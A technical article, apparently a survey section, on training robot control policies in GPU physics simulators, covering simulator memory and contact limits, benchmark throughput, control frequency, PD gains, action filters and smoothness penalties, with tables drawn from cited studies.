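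Memory use depends mostly on the number of copies. Tsounis and colleagues found that it grew linearly with that number in their solver and was not the main bottleneck for any robot they tested. Memory could be the main bottleneck in MJX with full self-collision. The 16.6 gibibytes in block A would fit on the 24-gigabyte card but not on a 12-gigabyte one, so the engineer would have to run fewer copies on the smaller card.

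MuJoCo Warp also reserves space for a maximum number of contacts and constraints, and both memory use and computing time grow with these limits. MuJoCo's documentation advises setting them as low as possible without overflowing, but they can be set too low. MuJoCo Playground's G1 task allows 8 contacts and 90 constraints per copy, and Al-Hafez and colleagues found that the robot reaches both limits just by standing. They raised the limits to 16 and 128 for their tests.

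A copy can use contact space that other copies leave unused, but the constraint limit applies to each copy separately. If a robot needs more constraints than the simulator can store, some contact forces may be missing, and a policy could learn to exploit positions where that happens. The simulator warns when either limit is exceeded, so an engineer who sees the warning during training should raise that limit before trusting the policy.

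### Why throughput figures mislead

When the timestep is halved, the simulator still performs the same number of physics steps per second, but each step covers half as much simulated time. Physics steps per second therefore hides the slowdown. Measuring speed in policy actions per second reveals it, provided the control frequency stays the same. Simulated seconds per real second is a better measure still, because it doesn't depend on how a step is defined.

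Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, compared seven simulators by physics steps per second, all with a timestep of 10 milliseconds. They used an RTX 5070 with 12 gigabytes and increased the number of copies as far as each simulator allowed. These are the speeds at that maximum for two scenes:

| Simulator | Franka arm moving at random: copies | Steps per second | 27 falling cubes: copies | Steps per second |
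|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 131,072 | 11.1 million | 2,048 | 22,000 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 524,288 | 3.5 million | 2,048 | 166,000 |
| MJX | 524,288 | 1.9 million | 512 | 5,300 |
| Isaac Lab | 32,768 | 1.9 million | 4,096 | 472,000 |

Genesis ran about three times as fast as MuJoCo Warp for the arm but less than one-seventh as fast for the cubes. Speed measured in a scene with few contacts is therefore a poor guide to the speed of training a hand that grips objects.

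Equal timesteps also don't make engines equally accurate, as the earlier grasp test showed. Madrona, another of the seven, was slightly faster than Isaac Lab on the cubes, at 481,000 steps per second. In a separate test that rolled a ball into a stack of cubes, Madrona's cubes ended up an average of 212 centimetres from where the real ones did, while the other simulators were off by 2.5 to 5.4 centimetres. Zhang and colleagues attribute Madrona's error to insufficient friction in its solver as they configured it.

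A solver that takes longer per step can still take less time overall if it stays stable at longer timesteps. On BDX, a two-legged robot without closed loops, Tsounis and colleagues measured about 240,000 steps per second for their solver and 6.1 million for MuJoCo Warp, about 25 times as many. They also simulated an Iron Man theme-park figure with 13 closed loops and parts weighing from 12 grams to 49 kilograms. There, their solver stayed stable with a timestep of 5 milliseconds, 25 times as long as the 0.2 milliseconds MuJoCo Warp needed. If the speeds from BDX carried over to Iron Man, the two solvers would take about the same time to simulate a second of motion. Those speeds may well not carry over, since the two robots are so different.

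Missing settings make many such comparisons impossible. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many solver iterations each simulator used, so a reader can't tell how much of Genesis's lead on the arm comes from doing less work per step. Tsounis and colleagues do, but they used 100 iterations with early stopping off for the scaling tests and 200 for the accuracy tests, so the published speed and accuracy come from different settings. To interpret a speed, a reader needs at least the timestep, the decimation, the solver and its iteration limits, the possible contacts, the number of copies and the graphics card. Al-Hafez and colleagues give nearly all of these for blocks A to C.

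None of these three benchmarks measures how changing only the timestep or only the iteration count affects speed, so an engineer has to measure k for their own robot. MuJoCo's command-line tools make this quick. The MJX tool reports total speed relative to real time as well as steps per second, so the engineer can see how much a shorter timestep slows the simulation. It would be better to repeat the measurement with a partly trained policy, because the robots in the tool's runs may not make the contacts that slow training.

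### Starting coarse and finishing fine

An engineer can avoid much of the cost by training at coarse settings first and switching to fine ones near the end. If a fraction f of the training steps use the coarse settings, then

slowdown = 1 + (1 − f)·p(k − 1)

For the running humanoid at k = 4, using coarse settings for the first 80% of training reduces the slowdown from 3.6x to about 1.5x.

Zakka and colleagues similarly saved time with terrain. They trained walking policies for 200 million steps on flat ground, then 100 million on rough ground. At their published speeds for the Berkeley Humanoid, that schedule takes about 83 minutes on one A100, compared with 165 minutes for 300 million steps on rough ground. The policies then walked on physical robots. So a policy can adapt to a harder simulation late in training, but rough terrain is a harder task, and the experiment didn't test whether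 late training removes an exploit.

The walking robot DR Legs would be a good test case. Tsounis and colleagues trained its policy with a timestep of 4 milliseconds and a decimation of 5, which took about 3.5 hours on an RTX 5090. To play back a fixed gait on the same robot, they used a timestep of 1.25 milliseconds. Training at that timestep with a decimation of 16 would keep the control frequency the same, but the physics would take about 3.2 times as long to compute, so the run would take up to about 11 hours. Using the finer timestep only for the last fifth of training would bring the total to up to about 5 hours.

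The policy may learn an exploit in the coarse stage that the fine stage can't undo. By the time of the switch, many learning algorithms have reduced the random variation in the policy's actions, so a policy that vibrates across the floor may never try an ordinary step and might only learn a weaker version of the vibration. Switching earlier or increasing the random variation again at the switch should help.

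The switch is also a convenient time to measure the policy's exploitation gap. If the gap is large and further training doesn't close it, the engineer can train a new policy at fine settings from the start.

Testing at fine settings is fast enough to do throughout training. Five hundred episodes of 1,000 actions are half a million steps, or 0.5% of a 100-million-step run. Even if the finer physics takes four times as long to compute, each test adds only about 2% to the training time. An engineer could train at coarse settings, test at fine settings after every tenth of the run, and switch to finer training only if the gap between coarse and fine results starts to grow.

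## Does a lower control frequency keep a policy from exploiting fast dynamics?

A lower control frequency keeps a policy from commanding fast oscillations, and in two hardware studies slower policies made the robot vibrate less. A lower frequency does not stop oscillations that start in the PD controller or the physics engine, and it delays the robot's reactions. It also isn't necessary for sim-to-real transfer, because some policies that output torques 200 times a second work well on real robots. These studies measured transfer to hardware, and apparently nobody has compared the exploitation gap at different control frequencies.

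### What holding an action prevents

With a timestep h and a decimation d, a policy acts 1/(h·d) times per simulated second. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), three robots acted at 50 Hz with a timestep of 5 milliseconds and a decimation of 4, while a fourth, with a timestep of 2 milliseconds, needed a decimation of 10 to act at the same rate. Between decisions, the target joint angles stay fixed while the PD controller keeps adjusting the torque.

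To shake a joint, a policy has to switch its command back and forth, and one full cycle takes at least two actions. A policy acting at 50 Hz can therefore alternate its command at no more than 25 Hz, while one acting at 200 Hz could reach 100 Hz.

This limit matters because policies are known to exploit simulators with fast commands. *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (2019) describes policies that change their outputs quickly, which works very well on a simulator's perfectly rigid bodies but makes a real robot oscillate because its parts flex. *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020) describes a common problem in which policies maximise reward with jerky motions that only a simulated motor could produce.

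The limit applies only to the command, and the robot can still oscillate at higher frequencies. A command that jumps back and forth between two values 25 times a second is a square wave, which also contains a 75 Hz component a third as strong as the 25 Hz one. Each jump can also make the joint ring. With a Kp of 40 newton-metres per radian and an inertia of 0.001 kg·m², a lightly damped joint rings at about 32 Hz after every new target. The physics engine can also produce vibration, as it did in Cheney's soft robots, and a slower command would not have prevented that.

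A slow policy may not observe fast vibration correctly. If it reads the joint angles 50 times a second, a 45 Hz vibration looks like a 5 Hz one.

An engineer who shortens the timestep but forgets to raise the decimation also raises the control frequency, which loosens this limit. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a cart balancing a pole, warns that maximising reward tends to produce commands that jump between extremes, and that these jumps come faster when the timestep is shorter. A more accurate simulation can then yield a policy that is worse for the hardware.

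### Letting the joint settle

A lower rate also makes a policy less sensitive to errors in the simulated motor. Suppose the remaining distance between a joint and its target shrinks to 37% every 20 milliseconds in simulation, but every 30 milliseconds on the real robot. By the time the policy makes its next decision, the joint has covered this much of the distance:

| Control rate | In simulation | On the real robot |
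|---|---|---|
| 200 Hz | 22% | 15% |
| 50 Hz | 63% | 49% |
| 25 Hz | 86% | 74% |
| 10 Hz | 99% | 96% |

At 200 Hz, the real joint moves about 30% less than the simulated joint did in training. At 10 Hz the difference is only 3%, so the policy hardly has to account for how the motor behaves.

Gangapurwala, Campanaro and Havoutis tested this idea on ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, in *Learning Low-Frequency Motion Control for Robust and Dynamic Robot Locomotion* (2022). They trained walking policies at 5 to 200 Hz in the RaiSim simulator. The timestep was always 2.5 milliseconds, so the decimation ranged from 2 to 80. They did not use domain randomization to train the policies that walked without terrain sensing.

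On the physical robot, the 200 Hz policy drove the joints so aggressively that they vibrated. The vibration weakened at lower rates and disappeared at 25 Hz and below. An 8 Hz policy walked at about 1.5 metres per second. Most of the policies were trained with an actuator network, a model of the real motors learned from data. Low-frequency policies trained without it also walked stably, but less smoothly.

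Gangapurwala and colleagues suspect that the fast policies overfitted to the simulated motors. The overfitting could be exploitation, if the aggressive commands earned reward that real motors would not have allowed, or it could be brittleness. Their experiment can't distinguish the two because they did not score the policies in a more accurate simulation.

A second set of results suggests that fast policies lacked some information. In these tests, the policies could sense the terrain, and the researchers ran each one 100 times on simulated stairs. Some also received a short history of joint angles and speeds, which lets a policy infer how the motors are responding.

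| Training | Success at 10 Hz | Success at 200 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 86% | 52% |
| Domain randomization | 93% | 59% |
| Joint history | 92% | 88% |
| Both | 94% | 95% |

Without either addition, the 200 Hz policy did far worse than the 10 Hz policy, and adding the joint history removed most of the difference. On scattered bricks, the 10 Hz policy still did slightly better with both additions, at 80% against 76%. The low rate therefore had much the same effect as the history, so an engineer who supplies the history has less reason to run the policy at a lower rate. These trials were simulated, so they don't show whether the history would also have stopped the vibration on hardware.

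Policies with lower control frequencies also tolerated longer delays between a command and its effect. The longest delay they handled without failing was 90 milliseconds at 5 and 10 Hz, 50 at 50 Hz and 20 at 200 Hz.

### Controller gains and jitter

The PD controller's gains determine how strongly a robot reacts to each command, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the control rate. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) varied both on a Franka Research 3 arm, testing a grid of 49 combinations of stiffness gain Kp and damping gain Kd. A high Kp makes a joint stiff, and a high Kd makes it overdamped, so it approaches its target slowly without overshooting.

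For each combination, they first matched the simulator to the robot, a step called system identification. They moved the real joints back and forth for four seconds, then used an optimiser to adjust the simulated stiffness, damping, friction and motor inertia until the simulated motion fitted the recording. In each of the 49 matched simulators, they trained policies to reach a target and ran them 30 times on the physical arm. They measured transfer by starting the simulated and real arms in the same position and calculating the squared difference between their joint angles and speeds.

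The gains that made the simulator fit best also gave the worst transfer. With stiff, overdamped gains, the modelling error after system identification was less than a tenth of the error elsewhere in the grid. Yet policies trained with those gains diverged most from simulation:

| Task | Mean error, stiff and overdamped | Mean error, all other gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching target joint angles | 0.043 | 0.010 |
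| Same task, with domain randomization | 0.060 | 0.018 |
| Reaching a target hand position | 0.198 | 0.123 |

The usual failure was a high-frequency oscillation. The PD controller was stable when it followed smooth commands, and the arm oscillated only when a policy controlled it. Randomizing the simulator's parameters by up to 10% did not stop the oscillation.

Bronars and colleagues attribute the paradox to how such a controller responds to errors. Heavy damping hides flexing in the joints, and high stiffness overcomes friction, so the real arm behaves much like an ideal one during the matching test. But the same gains turn a small deviation into a large torque. If the policy reacts to a slightly unfamiliar reading, the controller carries out the policy's command forcefully, which produces an even less familiar reading.

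The matching test may also have been too gentle to reveal the problem. It used a smooth motion that appears to have repeated every two seconds, and a good fit at that speed is weak evidence of how the arm responds to commands that change 50 times a second.

Bronars and colleagues then retrained the policies at control frequencies of 10, 20, 50 and 100 Hz. They counted a run as a jitter failure if the standard deviation of any joint's speed exceeded 0.04 radians per second over the last two seconds. The threshold separated the runs clearly, with a median standard deviation of 0.001 in runs that settled and 0.675 in runs that jittered. Across the whole grid, 21.8% of runs jittered at 100 Hz and 5.0% at 10 Hz. The share fell most steeply between 50 and 20 Hz.

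This is the best direct evidence that a lower control rate reduces oscillation on hardware, but it doesn't show that the policies were exploiting the simulator. The oscillation appeared on the real arm and would have earned no reward in a reaching task, so it looks more like brittleness.

The simulator's timestep may have contributed to the jitter. To keep training fast, the physics ran at 100 Hz, while the real arm's torque controller ran at 1,000 Hz. The control rate was also 100 Hz, so the policy acted on every physics step and was never trained on what happens between steps. Rerunning the trained policies with a 1-millisecond timestep and ten times the decimation would show whether they also jitter in a finer simulation. If they do and their returns fall, the drop in return is an exploitation gap.

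### Fast torque policies that transfer

Two studies show that a high control rate can transfer well. Both drop the PD controller and let the policy output torques directly.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a 200 Hz torque policy for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. The real robot walked on a sloping lawn, loose pebbles and an air mattress. They expected a torque policy to be harder to transfer than an ordinary position policy, but found no extra difficulty. The policy occasionally sent jerky commands, but the motors handled these without a filter.

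Zakka and colleagues used torque commands at 200 Hz to push and turn a foam block with a Franka arm. The policy succeeded in 85.7% of 35 trials on the real arm, but its control frequency may have been lower in training, where the simulator held each action for four steps. If each step lasted 5 milliseconds, the policy ran at 50 Hz in training and 200 Hz on the robot.

These policies differ from Gangapurwala and colleagues' vibrating 200 Hz policy in several ways, the most basic being that they command torques instead of target angles. When a target angle is held for only 5 milliseconds, the joint is still moving when the next target replaces it, so the command's effect depends on motion that the policy may not be able to predict. A torque command takes effect as soon as the motor delivers the torque, and on the A1 the measured torque followed the command closely. ANYmal's motors drive the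 joints through springs, which protects them from impacts but makes them harder to control.

The policies were also trained differently. The vibrating policy had trained without randomization. Chen and colleagues added sensor noise, varied the friction, pushed the simulated robots and penalised rapid changes in the action. Zakka and colleagues added random delays to both observations and actions. The torque policies also had hard limits of 33 newton-metres per joint on the A1 and 8 on the Franka arm. Early versions of the Franka policy still moved the block so fast that the arm exceeded its force limit and paused, which the researchers fixed by penalising torque.

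Because all of this changed together, we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered most. But direct torque control is not essential. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), a position policy controlled an earlier ANYmal at 200 Hz. According to Gangapurwala and colleagues, that policy needed a history of joint states to learn at all. The 2019 researchers also trained a policy at 20 Hz to get up after a fall and found that it performed identically at 100 Hz. They chose 100 Hz because the robot made less noise, so a higher rate doesn't always mean rougher motion.

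Hardware sometimes limits the control frequency. Zakka and colleagues lowered a robot hand's control frequency from 150 to 20 Hz because its USB driver could not keep consistent timing at higher rates.

### Control rate and learning speed

Most settings that guard against exploitation slow training, but a lower control rate often speeds it up. A 20-second episode contains 4,000 decisions at 200 Hz and only 200 at 10 Hz, so the lower rate makes it easier to tell which decision led to a reward. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) ran its simulator at 500 Hz for numerical stability and its policy at 100 Hz, and reports that the lower policy rate made learning more efficient and robust.

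The engineer has to adjust the discount factor γ when changing the rate. At each decision, the learning algorithm multiplies the value of later rewards by γ, so a reward n decisions away counts for γⁿ of its full value. With γ = 0.98, a reward loses half its value after 34 decisions. That is 6.8 seconds at 5 Hz but 0.17 seconds at 200 Hz, which is less than one stride. To keep the half-life at T seconds for a control rate f, Gangapurwala and colleagues set

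γ = exp(ln 0.5 / (f·T))

With T = 3 seconds, γ is 0.977 at 10 Hz and 0.9988 at 200 Hz. They also summed rewards at every physics step instead of at every decision, so that a policy that made decisions more often did not collect more reward for the same motion.

Lowering the control frequency while keeping the discount factor γ constant also lengthens the planning horizon in seconds. Bronars and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 and say they changed only how long the arm held each command. The discounting half-life would then have been 0.7 seconds at 100 Hz and 6.9 seconds at 10 Hz. Some of the reduction in jitter could come from the longer planning horizon.

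Even with the right discount factor, some algorithms fail at high rates. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved this for Q-learning, which estimates the return Q from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. If each action lasts δt seconds, then

Q(state, action) = V(state) + δt·A(state, action)

Here V is the policy's return from that state, and A is how much better or worse the action is per second. Suppose one action is better than another by 1 unit per second. Holding it for 100 milliseconds (one step at 10 Hz) raises Q by 0.1, while holding it for 5 milliseconds (one step at 200 Hz) raises Q by only 0.005. If the network's estimates are off by 0.02, the algorithm can still rank the two actions at 10 Hz but not at 200 Hz.

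Random exploration also weakens at higher control frequencies. If the policy adds an independent random push at each decision, short pushes mostly cancel out. The typical change in speed after one second is proportional to the square root of δt, so going from 10 to 200 Hz reduces it by a factor of about 4.5.

Tallec and colleagues compared DDPG, a standard algorithm of this family, with their own version, which learns V and A separately and scales its learning rate with δt. Averaged over five runs, DDPG performed worse at small timesteps on two simulated running robots, the Ant and the Half-Cheetah. Their version still performed well at small timesteps on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and the Ant, but it was unclear whether they reduced its performance on the Half-Cheetah.

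They did not test PPO, the algorithm used to train all the walking and arm policies in Gangapurwala's, Chen's and Bronars's studies. PPO is a policy gradient method, which directly estimates how to change the policy. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) shows that these methods have a similar problem, because their estimates become extremely noisy as the time between decisions approaches zero.

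In practice, a policy with a high control rate can take much longer to train. Gangapurwala and colleagues trained every policy for 20,000 iterations of 48,000 decisions each. Policies at 8, 10 and 25 Hz converged in under 10,000 iterations. An iteration took 0.4 seconds at 25 Hz and 1.5 seconds at 200 Hz, so the 25 Hz policy converged in little more than an hour, while the full 200 Hz run took about eight. The 25 Hz policy trained faster even though each of its iterations covered eight times as much simulated motion, because the simulator ran 1,920 copies of the robot for a second instead of 240.

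Chen and colleagues' torque policy ran at a higher rate than their position policies, which used three different stiffness gains. It learned more slowly at first but ended with a higher return. The policies also differed in action type, so the gain can't be attributed to the rate alone. *EvoControl* describes the same trade-off more generally: fast policies are hard to train, but a slow policy on top of a PD controller can't produce every useful behaviour.

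### Slower reactions

A policy can't respond to a push until its next decision. At 8 Hz the wait can last up to 125 milliseconds, during which a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 19 centimetres. The PD controller still resists the push, but only by holding the joints at their old targets.

Waiting makes a balancing robot's fall harder to correct. If the robot's centre of mass is half a metre above its feet and its joints stay still, the fall grows by a factor of e every 0.23 seconds. Between one decision and the next, it grows by 9% at 50 Hz, 74% at 8 Hz and 142% at 5 Hz.

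Gangapurwala and colleagues found that their 5 Hz policy for ANYmal could walk only slowly on the real robot and could not recover once it became unstable. In simulation on rough ground, the 8 Hz policy did worse than the 10 Hz one because it reacted too late, and 25 Hz gave the best mix of robustness and reaction speed. Below 5 Hz, the robot could not stay stable.

Chen and colleagues kicked a standing A1 robot downwards several times in a row. It fell after the second kick with a 50 Hz position policy, but survived three kicks with a 200 Hz torque policy, even though the third pushed its body to the floor. They attribute the difference to torque control, but the test can't separate that from the effect of the faster rate, and the kicks weren't identical.

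Some tasks can be done with very slow control. *Rapidly Learning Soft Robot Control via Implicit Time-Stepping* (2025) lowered the control rate for a simulated soft arm from the 3,500 Hz of earlier work to 10 Hz, and to 2 Hz for tasks with contact. The paper argues that very high rates often widen the sim-to-real gap because errors compound, but it also made several other changes at the same time.

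A policy can also choose its own control frequency. In *TARC* (2025), the policy chooses each action and how long to hold it, up to a set number of steps. On a four-legged Go1 robot, policies with limits of 4, 5 and 10 steps matched or beat a fixed high-frequency policy on hardware, before penalties. On a radio-controlled car, the difference in reward between simulation and reality was negligible with limits of 4 and 5 steps. It grew substantially with a limit of 10, which let the car hold one action for about 330 milliseconds while disturbances accumulated.

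The joint's settling time and the robot's falling time give a reasonable starting range for a fixed control rate. The joint in the earlier example covers 95% of the distance to its target in 60 milliseconds, during which the half-metre robot's fall grows by about 30%. Holding each action for 60 milliseconds gives a control rate of about 17 Hz. A robot with faster joints can act more often and still let them settle. If a robot has slow joints and a high centre of mass, there may be no rate that both lets the joints settle and corrects a fall in time, and it would need a better motor model or a joint history instead.

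## What do action filters and rate limits remove, and what do they hide?

Action filters and rate limits remove fast changes from the commands that reach the motors, so a policy has less to gain from shaking a joint faster than a real motor could. They don't prevent slower exploits, and filters add delay. They can also hide a problem, because the simulator still models fast motion just as inaccurately and the policy may still command that motion before the filter removes it. Apparently nobody has compared the exploitation gap with and without a filter. The available studies measure smoothness, reward within one simulator, or transfer to hardware.

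### Four ways to smooth a command

Exponential smoothing mixes each new action x into the previous smoothed command y:

y(new) = (1 − α)·y(old) + α·x

*From Knowing to Doing* (2023) uses an α of 0.1. How much smoothing that gives depends on the update rate. At 50 updates per second, y takes about 190 milliseconds to cover 63% of a sudden jump in x, but at 1,000 updates per second it takes less than 10 milliseconds.

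A Butterworth low-pass filter avoids this ambiguity, because the engineer sets a cutoff frequency fc in hertz. The first-order version is exponential smoothing with a time constant τ = 1/(2π·fc) and α = 1 − exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the time between updates. If the command swings at frequency f, then

share passed = fc / √(f² + fc²)
lag = arctan(f / fc)

With a 5 Hz cutoff, τ is 32 milliseconds and a 2 Hz motion lags by 22 degrees, or 30 milliseconds. A second-order filter suppresses fast commands much better but lags more:

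| Filter | Share of a 2 Hz motion passed | Lag at 2 Hz | Share of a 25 Hz shake passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, 5 Hz cutoff | 93% | 22° (30 ms) | 20% |
| Second-order, 5 Hz cutoff | 99% | 34° (47 ms) | 4% |
| First-order, 3 Hz cutoff | 83% | 34° (47 ms) | 12% |

A rate cap limits how far the command can move in one step:

y(new) = y(old) + clip(x − y(old), −Δ, Δ)

A rate limit leaves slow motion unchanged. With a cap of 5 radians per second, a joint target can swing about 0.4 radians either side of centre at 2 Hz without lag. But if a policy acts 50 times a second and alternates between distant extremes, the target moves back and forth by only 0.1 radians.

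The policy can also output the change itself, so that y(new) = y(old) + Δ·u, with u between −1 and 1. This allows the same targets as the rate cap. Both methods limit the size of each change, but not how often the command reverses. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) kept each change in the control surface within 0.01 degrees per step. One version of the controller still switched its pitch-rate command so often that the researchers added a low-pass filter.

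### Where the filter goes

The filter usually sits between the policy and the PD controller. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025), a second-order Butterworth filter smooths the target angles, a clip keeps them within 1.2 radians, the PD controller converts them to torques, and a second clip applies the real motor's limits. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), the filter for the two-legged robot Cassie sits between a policy that runs at 33 Hz and PD controllers that run at 2,000 Hz. A filter that updates at the faster rate turns each jump in the command into a curve, while one that updates only when the policy acts just makes the jumps smaller.

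Some designs filter only part of the command to avoid delaying the rest. *From Knowing to Doing* smooths the policy's feedback correction, then adds it to an unfiltered feedforward motion. *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) filters only the random noise its planner adds when generating candidate actions.

The same filter should run in training and on the robot. Adding a 5 Hz filter only on the robot introduces about 30 milliseconds of delay that was absent in training, and the 200 Hz policy of Gangapurwala and colleagues could handle only 20 milliseconds. Removing a filter that was present in training is also risky, because the real motors then receive raw commands that the simulated motors never received.

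A small mismatch between the filter used in training and the one used on the robot can be harmless. For the four-legged robot Jueying, *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* used a first-order filter with a 5 Hz cutoff in training and, as a safety measure, 3 Hz on the robot. At the robot's trotting frequency of 1.67 Hz, the lower cutoff adds about 18 milliseconds of delay and reduces the share of the command's amplitude that passes through from 95% to 87%. The policies still ran smoothly. The paper describes the filter as imitating the motors' limited response, which would make it an accuracy setting. But Jueying's motors have low gearing and good torque control, so they can probably follow commands well above 5 Hz, which would make the filter pessimistic in practice.

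### Why the policy needs to observe the filter

A filter's output depends on its previous output, so the same action can have different effects. Suppose a 5 Hz filter updates 50 times a second. Each update then moves the smoothed target about 47% of the way to the commanded position (α ≈ 0.47). If the policy commands 0.5 radians and the smoothed target is already at 0.5, it stays there. If the smoothed target is at −0.5, it moves only to −0.03. A policy that observes only the robot's joints and body may not be able to tell these situations apart.

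Adding y to the observations solves this for a first-order filter, but a second-order filter stores two numbers per joint, so both would have to be added. Adding past actions instead also works, because the filter's output is a weighted sum of them, and in this example the last four account for 92% of the weight. Cassie's policy receives two seconds of past observations and actions, which according to the paper helps it identify the filter along with the rest of the robot's dynamics.

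### Shaking on real robots

The robot that oscillated in *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* was a single leg that hops straight up and down. The simulator treated its parts as rigid, left out the drive train's dynamics and let the motors respond instantly. The leg oscillated in the researchers' first hardware experiments, although the reward they describe already penalised abrupt changes in torque.

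They fixed the problem without a filter by adding a reward term that penalises the squared distance between each target angle and the angle the joint actually reaches one step later. All six policies they then evaluated on the robot hopped on the first try, though the evaluation left out fixed-gain policies with high stiffness because those were unstable. In simulation, the best policies hopped about equally well with and without the new term. If the fast commands had been earning much reward, giving them up should have made the hopping worse, so this may have been a small exploit with a large effect on the hardware.

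*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* reports that an unfiltered policy for swinging a cart-pole pendulum upright broke the cart's plastic wheel in about two seconds. At one point the policy changed the motor voltage from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds, a rate of 782 volts per second. The researchers then used a first-order filter with a time constant of 0.3 seconds, both in training and in the lab. With commands limited to ±10 volts, this filter allows the voltage to change by at most about 67 volts per second.

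The filter protected the cart, but only one of the filtered policies the researchers tried in the lab worked, and its training had also randomized three motor parameters. That policy took 15 to 40 seconds to get the pendulum upright and stable, whereas in simulation it reached the upright region in about 2 seconds. The filter may be part of the reason, because at the pendulum's natural frequency for small swings, about 0.75 Hz, it passes only 58% of the command and delays it by 55 degrees. A separate policy for balancing the pendulum transferred without any filter.

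Extreme commands are not always a sign of exploitation. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) explains that switching between full-power extremes can be optimal when actions carry no penalty, and this can hold under accurate physics too. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-tonne skid-steer loader to swing itself onto its two front wheels. The policy commanded full speed backward, then forward, then backward again. It succeeded in 34 of 37 trials on the real machine, and all three failures occurred with the loader's arm higher than in training. They had measured the hydraulic drive's response and built it into the simulator. Their balancing policy could also run unfiltered, although an exponential filter improved it.

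### Building smoothness into the policy

An engineer can train a policy to produce smooth commands instead of smoothing them afterwards. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) divides these methods into those that change the network and those that add a penalty to its training. The penalty methods need no extra computation on the robot and add no filter memory for the policy to track.

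CAPS, the best-known penalty method, penalises the policy for choosing different actions in consecutive states (temporal smoothness) or in a state and a slightly perturbed copy of it (spatial smoothness). Spatial smoothness keeps sensor noise from making the robot shake.

Lipschitz-constrained policies limit that reaction directly. As *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) defines them, there must be a constant K such that

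|π(o₁) − π(o₂)| ≤ K·|o₁ − o₂|

for any two observations o₁ and o₂, where π is the policy. With a K of 2, sensor noise of 0.01 can change the action by at most 0.02. In practice, researchers often only encourage this. *DAMP* (2026), a humanoid walking method, penalises the squared gradient of log π(a|s), which measures how sharply the probability of an action a changes with the state s. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) instead builds the limit into the network's weights, which takes less graphics memory than a gradient penalty.

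Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared several of these methods on simulated tasks. Their own method, CATS, keeps only the temporal penalty and raises its strength steadily from zero during training. They prove that the temporal penalty also provides some spatial smoothness: if two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both of their actions towards the action taken there. LipsNet++ is a Lipschitz method. SAC, like PPO, is a learning algorithm, and each cell gives the return, then a smoothness score for which lower is smoother:

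| Task | No smoothing | CAPS | LipsNet++ | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 1,411 / 1.46 | 1,873 / 1.22 | 2,297 / 0.27 | 2,973 / 0.13 |
| Walker, PPO | 3,510 / 1.68 | 3,626 / 0.51 | 2,344 / 0.99 | 4,071 / 0.41 |
| Ant, SAC | 3,656 / 2.29 | 3,482 / 2.26 | 4,283 / 2.26 | 4,251 / 0.56 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 / 1.51 | 2,856 / 1.24 | 2,570 / 0.89 | 3,046 / 0.26 |

CATS made the policies much smoother without lowering their returns, though training took about 20% longer. As with the hopping robot, the fact that returns did not fall suggests that most of the shaking was not exploitation. However, the penalty might also have helped learning in some other way, which could have hidden a loss in returns caused by the smoothing.

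An older method, L2C2, hardly smoothed the policies in this comparison. According to *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026), this may be because L2C2's original penalty has no effect when two actions differ too much. A revised version smooths more strongly while maintaining performance on three tasks.

Ahn and colleagues also trained policies without domain randomization and tested them on a real Franka arm. The arm had to stay within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. An ordinary PPO policy succeeded for 3 of 36 targets, CAPS for 18 and CATS for 26. In simulation, all three succeeded every time. Smoothness clearly helped, but at a tolerance of 5 centimetres even CATS reached only 6 of the 36 targets, so other causes accounted for much of the gap between simulation and hardware.

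In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) found that smoothness reduced reward somewhat. They trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with limits on how fast its actions could change, set at 5 radians per second for the arms and 20 for the legs and waist. The limits are soft. As an action rate rises past 70% of its limit, the episode becomes increasingly likely to end early, and the policy then loses its future reward. The limits also cover joint acceleration, speed and torque.

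| Training method | Arm action rate (rad/s) | Leg and waist action rate (rad/s) | Return for following the commanded speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak smoothness reward | 4.57 | 11.99 | 39.0 |
| Strong smoothness reward | 1.72 | 5.92 | 36.0 |
| Lipschitz-constrained | 1.76 | 8.75 | 30.7 |
| Explicit limits | 0.65 | 5.02 | 35.0 |

The jerkiest policy had the highest return, about 11% more than the one with explicit limits. The extra return could come from exploitation or from quick corrections that a real robot could also make. Panchal and colleagues did not run this policy on the robot, so their results don't show which. They compared the explicit limits with the strong smoothness reward on a real G1. The limits reduced the arms' action rate from 0.25 to 0.10 but left the legs' almost unchanged, at 1.03 against 1.04.

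### Solo12 without a torque filter

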